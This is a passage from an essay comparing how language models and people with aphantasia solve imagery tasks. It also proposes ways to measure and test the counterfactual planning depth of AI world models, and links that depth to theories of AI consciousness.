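| GPT-4.1, text only | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, generating pictures | 2.04 |
| GPT-4.1, generating pictures | 1.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | 1.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 did better than the average person. McCarty and Morales say the same of OpenAI's o3 models, but the evidence for o3 itself is weaker because its p-value of 0.0067 was above the threshold of 0.0028 they had set to correct for multiple comparisons. Some other models did much worse than people, so not all language models have this ability.

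Three models also did a version of the task in which they generated a picture at each step and then modified it. o3 did worse this way than with text alone, although pictures might have helped if the task depended on them. The pictures may have been wrong. If a model draws the J beside the D instead of below it, for example, it has to recognise an umbrella from a misleading picture. Models did best when they used more reasoning tokens, the units of text they produce while working towards an answer.

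The human results suggest that vivid imagery gave little advantage. VVIQ scores had a weak negative correlation with performance (−0.17) that was not statistically significant. The one participant who scored 16 on the VVIQ had the fifth-highest performance score of all 100 people. Of the seven people with very vivid imagery, three were in the top quarter and the other four ranked between 77th and 94th.

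The correlation is more informative than one person's rank because it draws on all 100 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.03, so a substantial advantage for vivid imagers is unlikely. But each person had only 15 items, so scores partly reflected luck, which would have made any real relationship look weaker.

### Imagery, or a way to do without it?

McCarty and Morales describe their findings as evidence for "propositional reasoning-based mental imagery" in language models. This follows Pylyshyn's view that descriptions can serve the functions people attribute to mental pictures. But if imagery means a perception-like representation, reasoning with descriptions is an alternative to imagery.

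A model could find the umbrella using only descriptions, without anything like a picture. It could describe a D as a straight line with a curve on its right, work out that turning it left puts the line at the bottom and the curve at the top, and note that a hook now hangs from the middle. It would then have to think of a familiar object with a dome and a hooked handle. A person could follow the same steps.

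As with mental rotation, a correct answer doesn't show that anyone formed an image. McCarty and Morales take their results as a sign that methods other than imagery may be enough.

Their results don't rule out image-like states inside the models, though. McCarty and Morales mention research in which models trained only on text developed internal representations that matched a spatial layout. They therefore consider whether language models might do something like the spatial imagery that Phillips describes in people with aphantasia. Some recent language models were also trained on pictures, even though they received only text in this experiment. Their information about the shapes of letters and umbrellas may come partly from those pictures.

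Researchers could investigate this in models whose internal workings they can inspect. McCarty and Morales tested several such models, including DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Suppose researchers found a pattern in a model's activity that represented the J as being below the D. They could change the pattern to put the J above the D, without changing the instructions. If the model then stopped answering "umbrella" and gave an answer that suited the new arrangement, that would be good evidence that it had used a spatial layout, though it wouldn't show that the model had experienced one.

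### How far the comparison with aphantasia goes

Aphantasia is a reason not to use pictures as a test of counterfactual depth. People who report no visual images can still solve planning puzzles, so judging their foresight by the vividness of their images would underestimate it. We could make the same mistake with a system that produces no watchable video. A chess program that searches thousands of moves has more depth than a video generator that follows one scene, even if the chess program never represents how the board looks.

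Reading too much into vivid pictures would be the opposite mistake, because a video model might show every raindrop on a railway platform without representing the timetable.

People with aphantasia are a poor guide to a system that has never had any sensory experience. They have spent their lives seeing, and most say they dream in images. Many can also imagine sounds or textures. When they plan without a picture, they may rely on knowledge they first gained by looking, and some may have mental images that they do not consciously experience.

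The success of people with aphantasia doesn't show that a mind could develop the same abilities without ever seeing, hearing or touching anything. Even people blind from birth don't provide such a case, because they have other senses. Aphantasia also can't show whether a system with no senses would experience anything when it plans, because people with aphantasia are conscious in other ways.

This objection matters less for depth than for consciousness. Engineers can measure how many options an artificial system compares without finding a human who resembles it. If a program with no camera compares 50 routes correctly, its lack of sensory experience doesn't lower that count.

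### Measuring depth whatever the format

To measure how far ahead a system looks, researchers should check how long its predictions remain useful, not just how long it keeps producing them. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins everything after it. Its chance of getting all 20 of the first 20 steps right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It could generate 1,000 steps, but most would be worthless for planning. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, one model's planning success ranged from 74.7% to 14.0% depending on the horizon.

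The number of steps can also mislead when systems use steps of different lengths. Ten steps cover one second if each lasts a tenth of a second, but ten minutes if each lasts a minute. A system like H-JEPA, which works on several timescales, needs a separate measurement for each timescale. Researchers should report the number of steps and the time they cover, since a robot crossing a room and a program planning a week's deliveries may need very different amounts of each.

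A count of alternatives should include only meaningfully different courses of action. Routes that differ by a centimetre are hardly different plans, and several possible outcomes of one action are still one course of action. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) notes that Dreamer follows a single imagined trajectory from a sampled state, and proposes exploring many states in parallel. This could help an agent prepare for different outcomes, such as an enemy moving left or right, but it adds to counterfactual depth only if the agent also compares different actions.

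A rollout's format can limit depth indirectly, because some formats take longer to compute. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that the planning version of V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to choose an action, compared with about four minutes for a system that plans by generating pixels. If computing time were proportional to the number of options considered, V-JEPA 2 could compare about 15 times as many in those four minutes. Any extra depth would come from comparing more options, not from the absence of images itself.

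A system may also produce many long rollouts and ignore them. To find out whether it uses them, researchers can alter a rollout and see whether the choice changes. What they need to alter depends on the system:

| What the system predicts | What researchers could alter |
|---|---|
| Video frames | Add a collision to the frames for the preferred route |
| Internal states, with or without a decoder | Replace the predicted states for that route with those for a collision |
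| Words | Change a sentence so that it says the route is blocked |

If the system uses its rollouts, lowering the predicted reward of its chosen route should usually make it switch to another. In the delivery robot, changing the corridor's predicted reward at step 2 from 1 to 0 would lower the corridor's return from 1.28 to about 0.42, and the robot would then choose the kitchen. Changing only the decoder's drawings would not affect its choice.

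What a system predicts can affect how well it acts. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) reports that a navigation model collided with something in 18.05% of trials when it made no predictions about the future. The collision rate fell to 13.45% when the model predicted future states in a representation learned as part of its own training, but rose to 22.00% when it predicted features defined by another network.

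These figures show that predictions don't always help, but they don't quite show that the model used its predictions when choosing a path. The versions had different training targets, and learning to predict useful features might have improved the policy even if it didn't use the predictions later. A stronger test would alter one trained model's predictions just before it acted.

Researchers could also decode depth and the layout of objects from the model's predicted states. As with brain scans in aphantasia, this would show that the states contain the information, not that the system uses it. The alteration test is better evidence of use, although it can miss a rollout when the system has a backup. For example, a robot that had also memorised the safe route might ignore an altered rollout. Researchers would need to test the robot in unfamiliar places, where it couldn't rely on memory.

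A system that passed all these tests would have shown that it can compare possible futures and act on the comparison. Treating this as evidence of experience would also require a theory that links this ability to experience, as Friston's does for living things.

Butlin, Long and colleagues derive indicators of consciousness in AI systems from scientific theories of consciousness. On their approach, image-like rollouts would matter only if they had a role in one of those theories. A supporter of local recurrency theory, for example, would look for feedback loops in the part of a system that processes images, however far ahead the system planned. Someone who accepted Friston's proposal would have more reason to care about depth. But Friston doesn't say how many steps or options are enough, so even they couldn't tell from the delivery robot's two routes and two steps whether it experiences anything.
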